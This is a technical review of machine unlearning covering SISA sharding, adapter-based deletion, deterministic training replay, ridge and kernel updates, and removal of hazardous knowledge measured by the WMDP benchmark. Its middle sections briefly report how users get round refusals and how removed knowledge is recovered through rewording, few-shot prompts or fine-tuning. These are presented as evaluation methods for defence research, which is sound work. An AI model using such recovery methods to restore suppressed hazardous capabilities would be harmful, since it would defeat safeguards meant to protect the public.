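# Exact deletion by design and the verifiable removal of capabilities from AI models

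## Deleting data, removing knowledge and proving either

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. A hospital may need it when a patient withdraws consent, a security firm when an attacker has planted false examples in its data, and an AI developer when a model can provide information that could help someone build a weapon. Deleting the data files is not enough in any of these cases, because the trained model retains what it learned from them.

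Training a new model without the data works, but Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, estimate that this takes several weeks and costs millions of dollars for a modern deep network, and a provider may face thousands of deletion requests. Researchers have therefore looked for faster and cheaper methods. Some design the system from the start so that deletion is quick and provable, while others adjust an ordinary trained network until it behaves as though it had forgotten the data.

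### How one example spreads through a network

A neural network computes its output from weights, which are numbers that training sets. Training begins with random weights. At each step it draws a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's outputs are (the loss), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t; B_t)$$

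Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, $\ell$ for the loss, $\nabla \ell$ for its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the step size. An example in $B_t$ changes the weights directly once. It also alters every later step, because training computes each later slope at weights the example has already changed. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, count this dependence among the main reasons unlearning is hard. Subtracting the example's direct change afterwards would leave all its effects on later steps in place.

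Training is also partly random. The order of the batches and the timing of parallel hardware vary between runs, so two runs on identical data end at different weights. Comparing one model trained with the example to one trained without it therefore does not isolate the example's effect.

### Exact unlearning and certified removal

The whole training set is $D$. The forget set $F$ is the training data to be deleted, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is the rest. The retrained reference is the model that the same training procedure would produce from $R$ alone. It is the standard for deletion because data that never entered training cannot have influenced the result. Since training involves chance, the reference is a probability distribution over possible models, and a deletion method has to match that distribution.

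Exact unlearning means that the match is perfect:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\mathrm{Train}(D), F)\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Train}(R)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of the resulting weights, and the equality must hold for every training set and every forget set. Retraining from scratch satisfies it trivially. Mercuri and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which compares the distributions of the outputs on each input and allows the weights to differ.

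Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models trained on the same data can have different weights. Identical weights can also come from different data, so nobody can confirm exact unlearning by examining a finished model. The proof is about the unlearning procedure, and a skeptic also needs a way to check that the developer ran it.

Certified removal allows a measured gap. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined it for a single deleted example. For a forget set $F$, the same condition is that every set $T$ of possible models satisfies both of these inequalities:

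$$P\big(M(A(D), D, F) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(A(R) \in T\big) + \delta$$

$$P\big(A(R) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(A(D), D, F) \in T\big) + \delta$$

$A$ is the training algorithm, $M$ is the removal mechanism and $P$ is probability. $T$ stands for any property that an investigator might test for, such as "the weight on this feature exceeds 0.3". The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much likelier any such property can be in one case than in the other, and $\delta$ (delta) bounds the probability that this limit fails. The condition needs both directions because an investigator could detect a deletion that made some models either too common or too rare. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning.

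An investigator starts with even odds on whether a model was trained on a certain record that was later removed, or was never trained on it. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the evidence can shift those odds by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.72, whatever the investigator measures in the model. The investigator can therefore become at most 73% confident in either possibility.

Bringing the weights close to those of the retrained reference is not enough to guarantee deletion, as Guo and colleagues show with a simple case. Suppose a linear model has one weight per feature, each training example uses a different feature, and training leaves a weight at zero unless its example is present. If a removal method shrinks a deleted example's weight to a tiny non-zero number, the model is very close to the reference, but anyone who looks at that weight can tell that the example was in the training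 data. Guo and colleagues therefore add enough random noise during training to hide such residues.

The inequality comes from differential privacy, an older guarantee that limits the influence of each record during training, whether or not anyone later asks for its deletion. A differentially private model satisfies certified removal without a removal step, but it is usually much less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues add that the bound never reaches zero, and that a model influenced by no record would learn nothing. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar stored examples, is at the opposite extreme. It has no differential privacy, but deleting a record from it is exact and takes almost no computation, because each record is stored separately.

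Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had forgotten, usually without proof. Some authors, including Mercuri and colleagues, use the term for any unlearning that isn't exact, which covers certified removal too. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing what anyone can certify.

### Three claims that the word "forgotten" can make

A developer who reports that a model has forgotten something may mean that the data's influence, the knowledge, or the capability is gone. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

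Exact unlearning and certified removal deal with the influence of a specific list of data. A model without that influence can still give correct answers on the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data set of shapes from which someone deletes two circles and a star. The reference model, retrained on the remaining data, still recognises the deleted circles because many other circles remain, but it now gets the deleted star wrong because few other stars do. A method that made the model fail on the circles too would move it away from the reference.

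Knowledge is a matter of what the weights contain, whatever its source. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give this a formal sense for facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The information is gone if

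$$I\big(U(\theta); Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, had the true answer been 1949, the weights after unlearning would have looked the same apart from the randomness of training. Exact deletion of one encyclopedia article cannot achieve this when other pages in the retain set give the same date.

A capability is what a model can do on a type of task, regardless of which training data the ability came from. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who trains a model on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics and must later unlearn them. The model may no longer answer the questions in that collection but still solve hard problems of the same kind, using a skill it learned from the solutions. On their definition, the model may keep the skill only if a reference model retrained without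 the collection also has it. That rule is sensible for disputes over the use of data, but it does little to address concerns about weapons, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous when the reference model shares it, and a model can often rebuild an ability from related material.

A model trained to reply "I don't know" shows no sign of a capability under ordinary questioning, but the knowledge and the influence of the data remain in its weights.

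Researchers have not agreed on names for these tasks. Yoon and colleagues want to keep "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified data set and to call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, calling the removal of influence "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the harder task of using a few examples of a behaviour to produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on any instance of it. The two tasks coincide when the forget set already contains every instance. Even then, the resulting model lacks the capability only if the remaining data could not have taught it, as Triantafillou and colleagues assume in their illustration with the shapes.

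### From deletion requests to hazardous knowledge

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, described systems that could forget a piece of data and its "lineage" (everything computed from it). Their first motive was privacy. The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a right to be forgotten, and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Another motive was security, because a malware detector trained on planted samples stays vulnerable until it forgets them, and retraining one such detector took over a day. They proposed judging forgetting systems by how completely and how quickly they forget.

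The field then took its standard problem from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Machine-learning researchers have commonly read it as covering models trained on that data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this is still in dispute. The forget set for such a request is the records of the person who makes it.

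Large language models introduced a different purpose for removal, which is to prevent misuse. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts that get round the refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that providers should remove hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, before serving a model. A model that lacks this knowledge cannot reveal it even if its refusals fail. Most of the measurements concern biology and cybersecurity.

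When the aim is to remove knowledge, a person's records no longer define the forget set. Li and colleagues tried to remove a whole domain using limited samples of it, such as a collection of biology papers, and judged success by the model's answers, without a retrained model for comparison. Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a good boundary around what to remove. High-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, but few people would want a model that lacks it.

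### Measuring what is left

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark for this purpose, at a cost of more than $200,000. Its multiple-choice questions have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The first release had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning through prompts, lists 3,668 in the current version: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The questions avoid the most sensitive material and cover its precursors, neighbours and components, because Li and colleagues expected that a model that lacked this knowledge would also lack the rest. They checked this with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

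Researchers usually report WMDP alongside MMLU, a general test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, to check whether unlearning removed other knowledge too. CUT, the unlearning method Li and colleagues introduced, lowered the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions and only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. However, the score fell sharply in virology, the MMLU subject closest to the targeted knowledge.

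A high WMDP score does not mean a model is dangerous, since building a weapon takes planning and reasoning that isolated questions do not test. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge, but a model that still has the knowledge and has only stopped giving the answers also scores low. Yoon and colleagues therefore class WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability, which cannot show equivalence to retraining. Multiple-choice questions also do not test whether a model can reason from missing facts that a user supplies in the prompt, a case Bogen and colleagues raise.

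An elicitation test checks whether a model is merely withholding answers. The tester prompts the model or fine-tunes it (trains it briefly further), within a stated budget, to see whether the removed capability returns. Even low-effort attempts often worked against the unlearning methods of 2024. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that simple rewording, or five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold, and that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the model's performance from before unlearning.

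Testing a model by fine-tuning it on the subject it was meant to forget may teach it that subject again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts that do not help anyone guess the others. They unlearned five groups of 157 questions, fine-tuned the model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. Any correct answers above chance must then come from information still in the weights. The unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. That is far more than guessing could explain, since pure guessing would give 38% against an original score of 65%. Facts that a model had learned in a separate fine-tuning phase were easier to remove than facts from its main training, so tests on artificially added facts may make a method look more effective than it is.

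The stated budget matters because a failed attempt shows only that this much effort was not enough. Li and colleagues used automated prompt search to attack a model treated with CUT and still got gibberish after 2,500 steps, whereas the untreated model gave the answers in fewer than 50. But Deeb and Roger later used 628 training questions to undo methods including RMU, which had replaced CUT in later versions of Li and colleagues' paper.

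Any model will learn a subject with enough training, so the fairest test of removal compares how quickly the model relearns the subject with how quickly a model retrained without the deleted data learns it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works. Of the three approximate methods they tested, only plain fine-tuning stayed close to retraining when they tried to recover the deleted class.

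### What to ask of a design

Bourtoule and colleagues wanted a deletion scheme to be intelligible, accurate, faster than retraining, provable, applicable to any kind of model and light in overhead. They had privacy in view. With hazardous knowledge added, the questions to put to each design are these:

- What unit can someone delete? It may be a single record, everything from one source, or a whole labelled domain. A design that can drop only a domain is of no use to a person who wants one photograph removed, and deletion record by record helps little when nobody can list the records that teach virology.
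- What does the guarantee cover, and how strong is it? A proof may establish that influence is gone, exactly or within $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. For knowledge and capability the evidence is more often an elicitation test with a budget.
- What leaks? Leakage is influence of the forget set that reaches parts of the system which deletion leaves in place. Bourtoule and colleagues, who train separate models on separate shards of the data, considered adding a controller that would learn which model to trust. They decided against it, partly because the controller would itself need retraining whenever someone deleted data it had learned from.
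- What does it cost in training, deletion, storage and accuracy? Designers can often lower one of these by raising another. A nearest-neighbour classifier deletes a record for almost nothing, but it has to keep every other record in storage for as long as it runs.

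## Sharded retraining and exact replay of training

Retraining on the retain set gives a provable deletion, but it takes about as much compute as the original training. Two designs are meant to keep the deletion provable while repeating less of the training. Sharding divides the data among separate models, so that deleting an example affects only one of them. Deterministic replay logs every step of one model's training, so that the developer can return to the point before the forget set first appeared and run the rest again without it.

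### How SISA trains and deletes

Bourtoule and colleagues named their sharded design SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training data at random into $S$ shards of equal size, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. One model trains on each shard. The models never exchange weights or gradients.
3. Each shard is further split into $R$ slices. Its model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on up to the whole shard. Before adding each slice, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment.
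4. To answer a query, all $S$ models make a prediction, and the system takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.
5. To delete an example from slice $r$ of a shard, the developer removes it from the data, reloads that shard's checkpoint from before slice $r$ and repeats the training from there. The other $S-1$ models stay as they are.

The proof rests on the isolation in step 2. Let $D_j$ be the data in shard $j$. The weights of model $j$ depend only on $D_j$ and on that model's own random choices $\omega_j$:

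$$w_j = A(D_j, \omega_j)$$

Suppose the whole forget set $F$ lies in shard 1. Every other shard holds the same data whether or not anyone ever collected $F$, so the other models already have the right distribution. In shard 1, the reloaded checkpoint comes from slices that contain no deleted example, and every later step uses only retained data. The random choices are independent between models, so with $w_1'$ for the retrained weights, the whole ensemble matches:

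$$\mathcal{L}(w_1', w_2, \dots, w_S) = \mathcal{L}\big(A(D_1 \setminus F, \omega_1), A(D_2, \omega_2), \dots, A(D_S, \omega_S)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the retrained reference. If the models had shared gradients during training, $F$ would have influenced $w_2$ and the rest, and the equality would fail. For the same reason, the vote in step 4 must not use parameters learned from the training data.

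The proof shows that the result is equivalent to an ensemble of $S$ small models, not to one large network trained on the retain set, which would often be more accurate. It also assumes that the split into shards reveals nothing about the deleted data. A random split is safe, but Dukler, Bowman and colleagues warn in *SAFE* (2023) that a split computed from the data may leak information unless the developer adds the kind of noise used in differential privacy.

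They also cite a proof that SISA's perfect guarantee does not extend to adaptive requests, which depend on the trained model. If people look at the model before choosing what to delete, their choice carries information about the random draws used to train it, and deletion leaves most of those draws in place. A developer makes an adaptive request by tracing a dangerous answer back to its source documents and then deleting them.

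### What sharding saves and what it costs

For a single deletion, $S$ shards reduce the retraining by a factor of $S$. Slicing adds less. If training with $R$ slices takes the same total time as training without them, a deletion repeats on average this share of the shard's training:

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

Even very fine slicing therefore saves at most a third on average. The later stages take longest because they use most of the shard's data, and every deletion requires repeating the last one.

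In their 2019 experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each, which requires storing about 1,000 checkpoints. They compared SISA with retraining one model from scratch, measuring speed by the number of examples each had to reprocess. SISA was 4.63 times faster for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. SISA did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

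The difference comes from how much data each model is trained on. With 20 shards, a model has about 3,000 examples of each digit in the house-number set but only about 64 photographs of each ImageNet class. Starting every model from a network already trained on public data closes most of the gap. With 10 shards and a simpler set of 100 classes, top-five accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The guarantee then does not cover the public data, because deletion leaves the network trained on it unchanged.

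These savings also assume that training time is proportional to the amount of data, which may not hold for small models. In *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026), training the full system took 83 seconds with 5 shards and 326 seconds with 20. Retraining a single shard took about 6 seconds in most configurations, so adding shards hardly sped up deletion.

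Several later designs try to recover the lost accuracy by changing what each model learns from. For regression problems, *Coded Machine Unlearning* (Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami, 2020) adds shards together in random combinations, so that each small model learns indirectly from more of the data. It reports lower error than plain sharding for the same amount of deletion work, although each example must be removed from every combination that includes it. *IDSISA* (2026) adds distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and new ways to partition the data. Ordinary shard training still takes 59.9 of its 66.1 minutes of initial training. Training a model on the full data set takes another 5.3 minutes, and anything the system keeps from such a model could cause leakage.

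### Why a scattered domain defeats random shards

People who want their own data removed usually ask for a few records each, but removing a hazardous domain means deleting many documents at once. Suppose $k$ documents are spread at random over $S$ shards. Each document misses a given shard with probability $1 - 1/S$, so all of them miss it with probability $(1 - 1/S)^k$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

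$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right)$$

With 20 shards, deleting one document affects 1 shard, deleting 20 affects about 12.8 on average, and deleting 100 affects about 19.9. After 14 deletions, the developer can expect to retrain more than half of the system. The formula also explains Bourtoule and colleagues' experimental rule of thumb that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than $3S$ deletions. With 20 shards, that limit is 60 deletions, which are expected to affect 95% of the shards.

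Adding shards only postpones the problem. With 1,000 shards, deleting 5,000 scattered documents still affects about 993 shards, and each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. A web-scale training corpus may well contain more than 5,000 documents about virology. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for much rarer deletion requests. They cite a study of requests to Google under the right to be forgotten, which suggested that people ask to delete about one record in a million.

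### Sharding by topic

The calculation changes if the developer chooses in advance which shards the documents go in. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated people in three countries with different rates of deletion requests, and placed the data most likely to be deleted in a few small shards. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

For hazardous knowledge, the equivalent is to put every document about the domain, such as virology, in one shard. Deleting the domain then means discarding one model, with no retraining. However, that model is the only one trained on the subject, so in a majority vote of 20 models the other 19 outvote it. The system therefore needs a way to send virology questions to the virology model, and a component that learns to do this must itself be trained on the data.

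Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, which used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They put five classes in each of two shards and then deleted a whole class, such as dogs. An ordinary network was 81.67% accurate before deletion and took 69.86 seconds to retrain. Their best sharded version with three slices per shard was 73.12% accurate and took 17.33 seconds.

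That version includes a router, a small network that chooses which shard's model should answer. With two shards, accuracy was 66.19% without the router. With three, the router made a difference of 19 points. Mahi and colleagues trained the router on images from every class and left it in place after deletion. They argue that this preserves isolation because the router learns only shard numbers, not class names. But the dog photographs helped set the router's weights, so the system's distribution does not match the retrained reference. Their evidence for exact unlearning is that the system never answers "dog" afterwards, which tests its behaviour but not the router's weights.

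In the same experiment, when slicing by topic put new classes in each slice, a model trained only on the newest slice forgot the earlier classes. To counter this, Mahi and colleagues had to mix in 30% of the earlier examples at each stage. The original SISA avoids the problem by training on all the earlier slices again, which takes more compute.

### What separate models fail to learn together

Models trained on separate shards also miss what they could learn from combining the shards. Dukler and colleagues measured this on seven image-classification datasets. Their system used one large pretrained, frozen vision network and gave each shard an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts what the network does. For comparison, they rebuilt SISA with the same adapters. An adapter trained on all the data at once was 85.0% accurate on average, and 75.7% accurate on Stanford Cars, a dataset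 of similar-looking car models.

| Accuracy | 8 shards | 64 shards | 256 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, average of seven sets | 81.4% | 68.5% | 63.3% |
| SAFE, average of seven sets | 82.8% | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| SISA, Stanford Cars | 55.8% | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| SAFE, Stanford Cars | 62.1% | 47.4% | 36.2% |

SAFE gives up some of the isolation between shards. A "shard graph" specifies which other shards each adapter may learn from, and deleting an example means retraining every adapter that had access to it. If each shard links to $d$ others at random, the amount of data to reprocess grows with $d^2$, because about $d$ adapters used the deleted example and each learned from its own set of $d$ shards. If the shards instead form closed groups of $d$, all the affected adapters share the same data, and the amount to reprocess grows only with $d$. Dukler and colleagues therefore used closed groups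 and put related classes together. They also combined the adapters with a classifier based on class prototypes, which are averages from which a deleted example can be subtracted.

They also tested separating domains, using pictures of the same 126 kinds of object in four styles: clip art, sketches, photographs and paintings. With plain sharding, accuracy was 67.9% when the styles were kept in separate shards and 70.0% when each shard mixed them. For SAFE, the figures were 73.4% and 76.1%. These losses of two to three points are modest, but they are only a rough guide to the effect of separating text by topic, because the styles shared all their categories and a frozen network had already learned general vision.

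The links in a shard graph have a direction, which could help with removing hazardous knowledge. Dukler and colleagues point out that a shard nobody expects to delete, such as carefully vetted data, can be open to every adapter without making deletion require more computation. A developer could let the virology adapter learn from general biology while no other adapter learns from virology. Discarding the virology adapter would then remove the influence of everything in its shard. It would not remove virology that someone had filed under general biology or that was already in the frozen network.

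The accuracy lost to sharding seems to depend heavily on the frozen network. Sharding reduced accuracy most on image sets unlike the network's own training data, such as Stanford Cars. Dukler and colleagues think that for more familiar images, the network already contained most of what the shards could have learned from one another. If so, sharding reduces accuracy least when the base model already contains most of the relevant information, which is also when deleting a shard removes the least from the model.

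### Switching off adapters in language models

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) extended sharding to language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its design, S3T, uses adapters, each of which adds a small trainable correction to the frozen weights of a layer. S3T trains the adapter in the last layer on slice 1. It then freezes that adapter and trains the one in the layer below on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on down the network.

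If someone deletes an example from slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and every later one. The first two adapters never learned from slice 3, so the deleted example has no influence on the remaining model, which can be used immediately without retraining. However, the model also loses what it learned from the other examples in the switched-off slices, so it corresponds to a model trained on only part of the retain set.

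A deletion from slice 1 would switch off everything, so S3T trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has slices 2, 3 and 4. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proved that using more orders than slices does not increase the expected number of deletions before the system needs full retraining. When some slices are more likely to be deleted than others, S3T uses orders that train those slices late.

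S3T reduced accuracy only slightly. Meta's language model Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% on MMLU after fine-tuning with S3T and 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a test with 1,000 deletions from an image set, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to process the deletions, and full retraining took 25 times as long. However, the extra copies must be trained before the system goes into use.

S3T guarantees deletion only for fine-tuning data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that nobody will ask to delete data from pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model is trained on most of its text. Most of a model's knowledge of biology probably comes from that phase. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters, and sharding as impractical once a model has been trained without it.

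### Replaying a logged training run

Deterministic replay uses a single model without shards. If a computer starts from the same weights and receives the same batch, random numbers and step size, it should produce the same next weights. A developer who has recorded all these inputs can repeat any stretch of training exactly, or repeat it without certain examples. Abdullah X (2025) built such a system for language models in *Unlearning at Scale*.

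During training, the system logs which examples each small batch contains and in what order, along with the random seed, the step size and the points at which the weights change. It also saves checkpoints at intervals. Each checkpoint must include the optimizer's state as well as the weights, because later steps use the optimizer's running averages of past slopes.

To delete a forget set, the developer finds the first step that used any of it and loads the latest checkpoint from before that step. The system then copies the training data without the deleted documents and reruns the log, replacing each deleted document with dummy text that adds nothing to the loss. The loss has to be a sum rather than an average, since removing a document from an average would give the remaining ones more weight. If every document used in a weight update has been deleted, the system skips the update.

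Moving the remaining documents up to fill the places of deleted ones, instead of leaving those places blank, changes the contents of later batches and which examples the random numbers fall on. Abdullah X tried both methods on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. In all four deletion tests, replay with blanks matched a separate run of the same program bit for bit, while closing the gaps led to different weights. Either kind of run could serve as the retrained reference, so a developer who claims exactness has to state which one they used.

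Bit-for-bit equality also depends on the hardware and software. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and later steps carry the change forward. Abdullah X fixed the software versions, forced the graphics processor to use deterministic operations and ran each model on a single processor. With this setup, replay reproduced all 2,775,208,960 numbers in Pythia 2.8B and the optimizer's state after a random 5% of the training documents were deleted. Replay also worked for Llama 3.2 1B. The replay and the run it was compared with shared most of their code, so a mistake in that code could have affected both. Abdullah X did not test training spread over many processors, which is how developers train the largest models.

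All these experiments started from pretrained models and logged only the additional training. The method cannot delete data from an unlogged training run.

In the Llama experiment, Abdullah X deleted 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Scores on the deleted questions hardly changed, even though the deletion was exact. The training had been gentle, and he had not measured the model's scores on these questions before training, so it is unclear how much the model had learned from them.

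### Why early data is expensive to delete

Replay has to repeat everything after the first deleted document, including steps that used only retained data. Suppose training passes once over the corpus and $m$ deleted documents lie at random places in it. They divide the run into $m+1$ stretches of equal expected length, and only the first stretch can be kept. The expected share to repeat is therefore about

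$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

This assumes a checkpoint immediately before the first deleted document. With fewer checkpoints the share is higher. For scattered documents, replay starts out much more expensive than sharding, and the two become about equally bad:

| Documents to delete | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of sharded training to repeat | Share of replayed run to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 50% |
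| 5 | 4.5 | 23% | 83% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% | 99% |

Replay takes even longer when training makes several passes over the data, because every document appears in the first pass. With five passes, deleting even one document means repeating at least 80% of the run.

The measured times agree with the formula. Deleting the random 5% from Pythia 2.8B took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. In the smaller model, deleting 20 documents from the start of training required repeating the whole run, while deleting 203 documents from near the end required repeating 40.8% of the steps.

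For Pythia 2.8B, the log took 4.1 megabytes and a single checkpoint took 11.1 gigabytes, so storage depends mostly on how many checkpoints the developer keeps. Any checkpoint saved after the model trained on the first deleted document still carries that document's influence, and the developer must destroy it along with the old model. The log also keeps the deleted documents' identifiers, which may be a problem if an identifier reveals a person's name.

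Data used late in training takes little compute to delete, so a developer could put a labelled hazardous domain at the very end. The checkpoint saved just before that domain would then be the retrained reference, and deletion would require no rerun. But developers normally go on to train a language model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If they started this further training from the model trained on the hazardous material, they would have to repeat it from the clean checkpoint after a deletion.

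## Linear and kernel models

Sharding and replay both repeat some of the training. Some simpler models avoid this because their weights depend on the data only through a few sums, and a developer can delete an example by subtracting its terms from those sums. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) lists linearity as one of four principles for designing systems that delete data efficiently. Two of the others are modularity, the idea behind sharding, and laziness, postponing computation until a query arrives, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

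### Subtracting an example from ridge regression

Ridge regression predicts a number $y$ from a list of $d$ features $x$, using the weighted sum $w^\top x$. Training finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

$$A w = b, \qquad A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad b = \sum_i x_i y_i$$

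Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the solution is $w = A^{-1}b$. Each example adds one term to $A$ and one to $b$, and the order of the examples makes no difference. To delete $(x, y)$, the developer computes

$$A' = A - x x^\top, \qquad b' = b - x y, \qquad w' = A'^{-1} b'$$

Retraining on the retain set would compute the same two sums and so give the same weights. Because training is deterministic, identical weights satisfy the definition of exact unlearning.

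For three examples with one feature each, $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,7)$, and $\lambda = 1$, we get $A = 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15$ and $b = 2 + 6 + 21 = 29$, so $w = 29/15$, or about 1.93. Deleting $(3,7)$ leaves $A' = 15 - 9 = 6$ and $b' = 29 - 21 = 8$, so $w' = 8/6$, or about 1.33. Retraining on the other two examples gives $1 + 4 + 1 = 6$ and $2 + 6 = 8$, so the weight is the same.

Solving for $w'$ from the new sums takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. A developer who stores $A^{-1}$ can use the Sherman-Morrison formula instead, which takes only about $d^2$:

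$$A'^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1} x x^\top A^{-1}}{1 - h}, \qquad h = x^\top A^{-1} x$$

The number $h$ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the example pulls the fit towards its own label. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) derives the matching change in the weights:

$$w' = w + A^{-1} x\, \frac{x^\top w - y}{1 - h}$$

In the worked example, $h = 9/15 = 0.6$ and the model's error on the deleted example is $5.8 - 7 = -1.2$. The formula gives $29/15 + (3/15)(-1.2)/0.4 = 8/6$, as before. With 1,000 features, the shortcut takes roughly a million operations instead of a billion.

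A similar formula deletes $r$ examples at once by inverting an $r \times r$ matrix. *Efficient Multiple Incremental Computation for Kernel Ridge Regression with Bayesian Uncertainty Modeling* (Chen, Abdullah and Park, 2016) recommends it only while $r$ is smaller than the number of features. For larger deletions, the developer can subtract all the terms and then solve $A'w' = b'$ once, so deleting 5,000 examples takes 5,000 subtractions and one solution. Unlike with sharding, the amount of computation does not depend on how the deleted examples were scattered through the data.

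For models where $d$ is so large that even $d^2$ operations are too many, *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives an update for deleting $k$ examples that takes about $k^2 d$ operations. The update computes the predictions a retrained model would make for the deleted examples, then adjusts the weights to produce them. The result is approximate because the adjustment stays within the span of the deleted examples' feature vectors, while retraining can also move the weights in other directions.

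### What can spoil the equality

The developer must destroy the old sums as well as the old weights. Anyone who has both the old and new sums can subtract one from the other and recover the deleted record. In the worked case the differences are 9 and 21, so the example was $(3,7)$ or $(-3,-7)$.

Preprocessing can also leak information about deleted examples. Developers usually rescale each feature by its average and spread over the training set, which included the deleted example. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, deleted records from ridge models of crystal properties but kept the original rescaling. The resulting models exactly match those retrained on the same rescaled features, but not those produced by repeating the whole process without the deleted records.

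They also had to account for a penalty that grows with the size of the training set, as in many programs. Deleting one example then lowers the penalty from $n\lambda$ to $(n-1)\lambda$, which changes every diagonal entry of $A$, so subtracting $xx^\top$ alone would give the wrong weights.

### Kernel models keep their training examples

A kernel model can fit curves that a linear model cannot. It uses a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are, and predicts with a weighted sum over the training examples:

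$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

Aldaghri and colleagues explain that the best-fitting model of a broad class is always a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. For kernel ridge regression without a constant term, the weights are $\alpha = Q^{-1} y$, where $Q = K + \lambda I$ and $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of similarities between training examples. Computing the inverse from scratch takes on the order of $n^3$ operations.

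To delete an example, the developer reorders the table so that the example comes last and splits the stored inverse into blocks:

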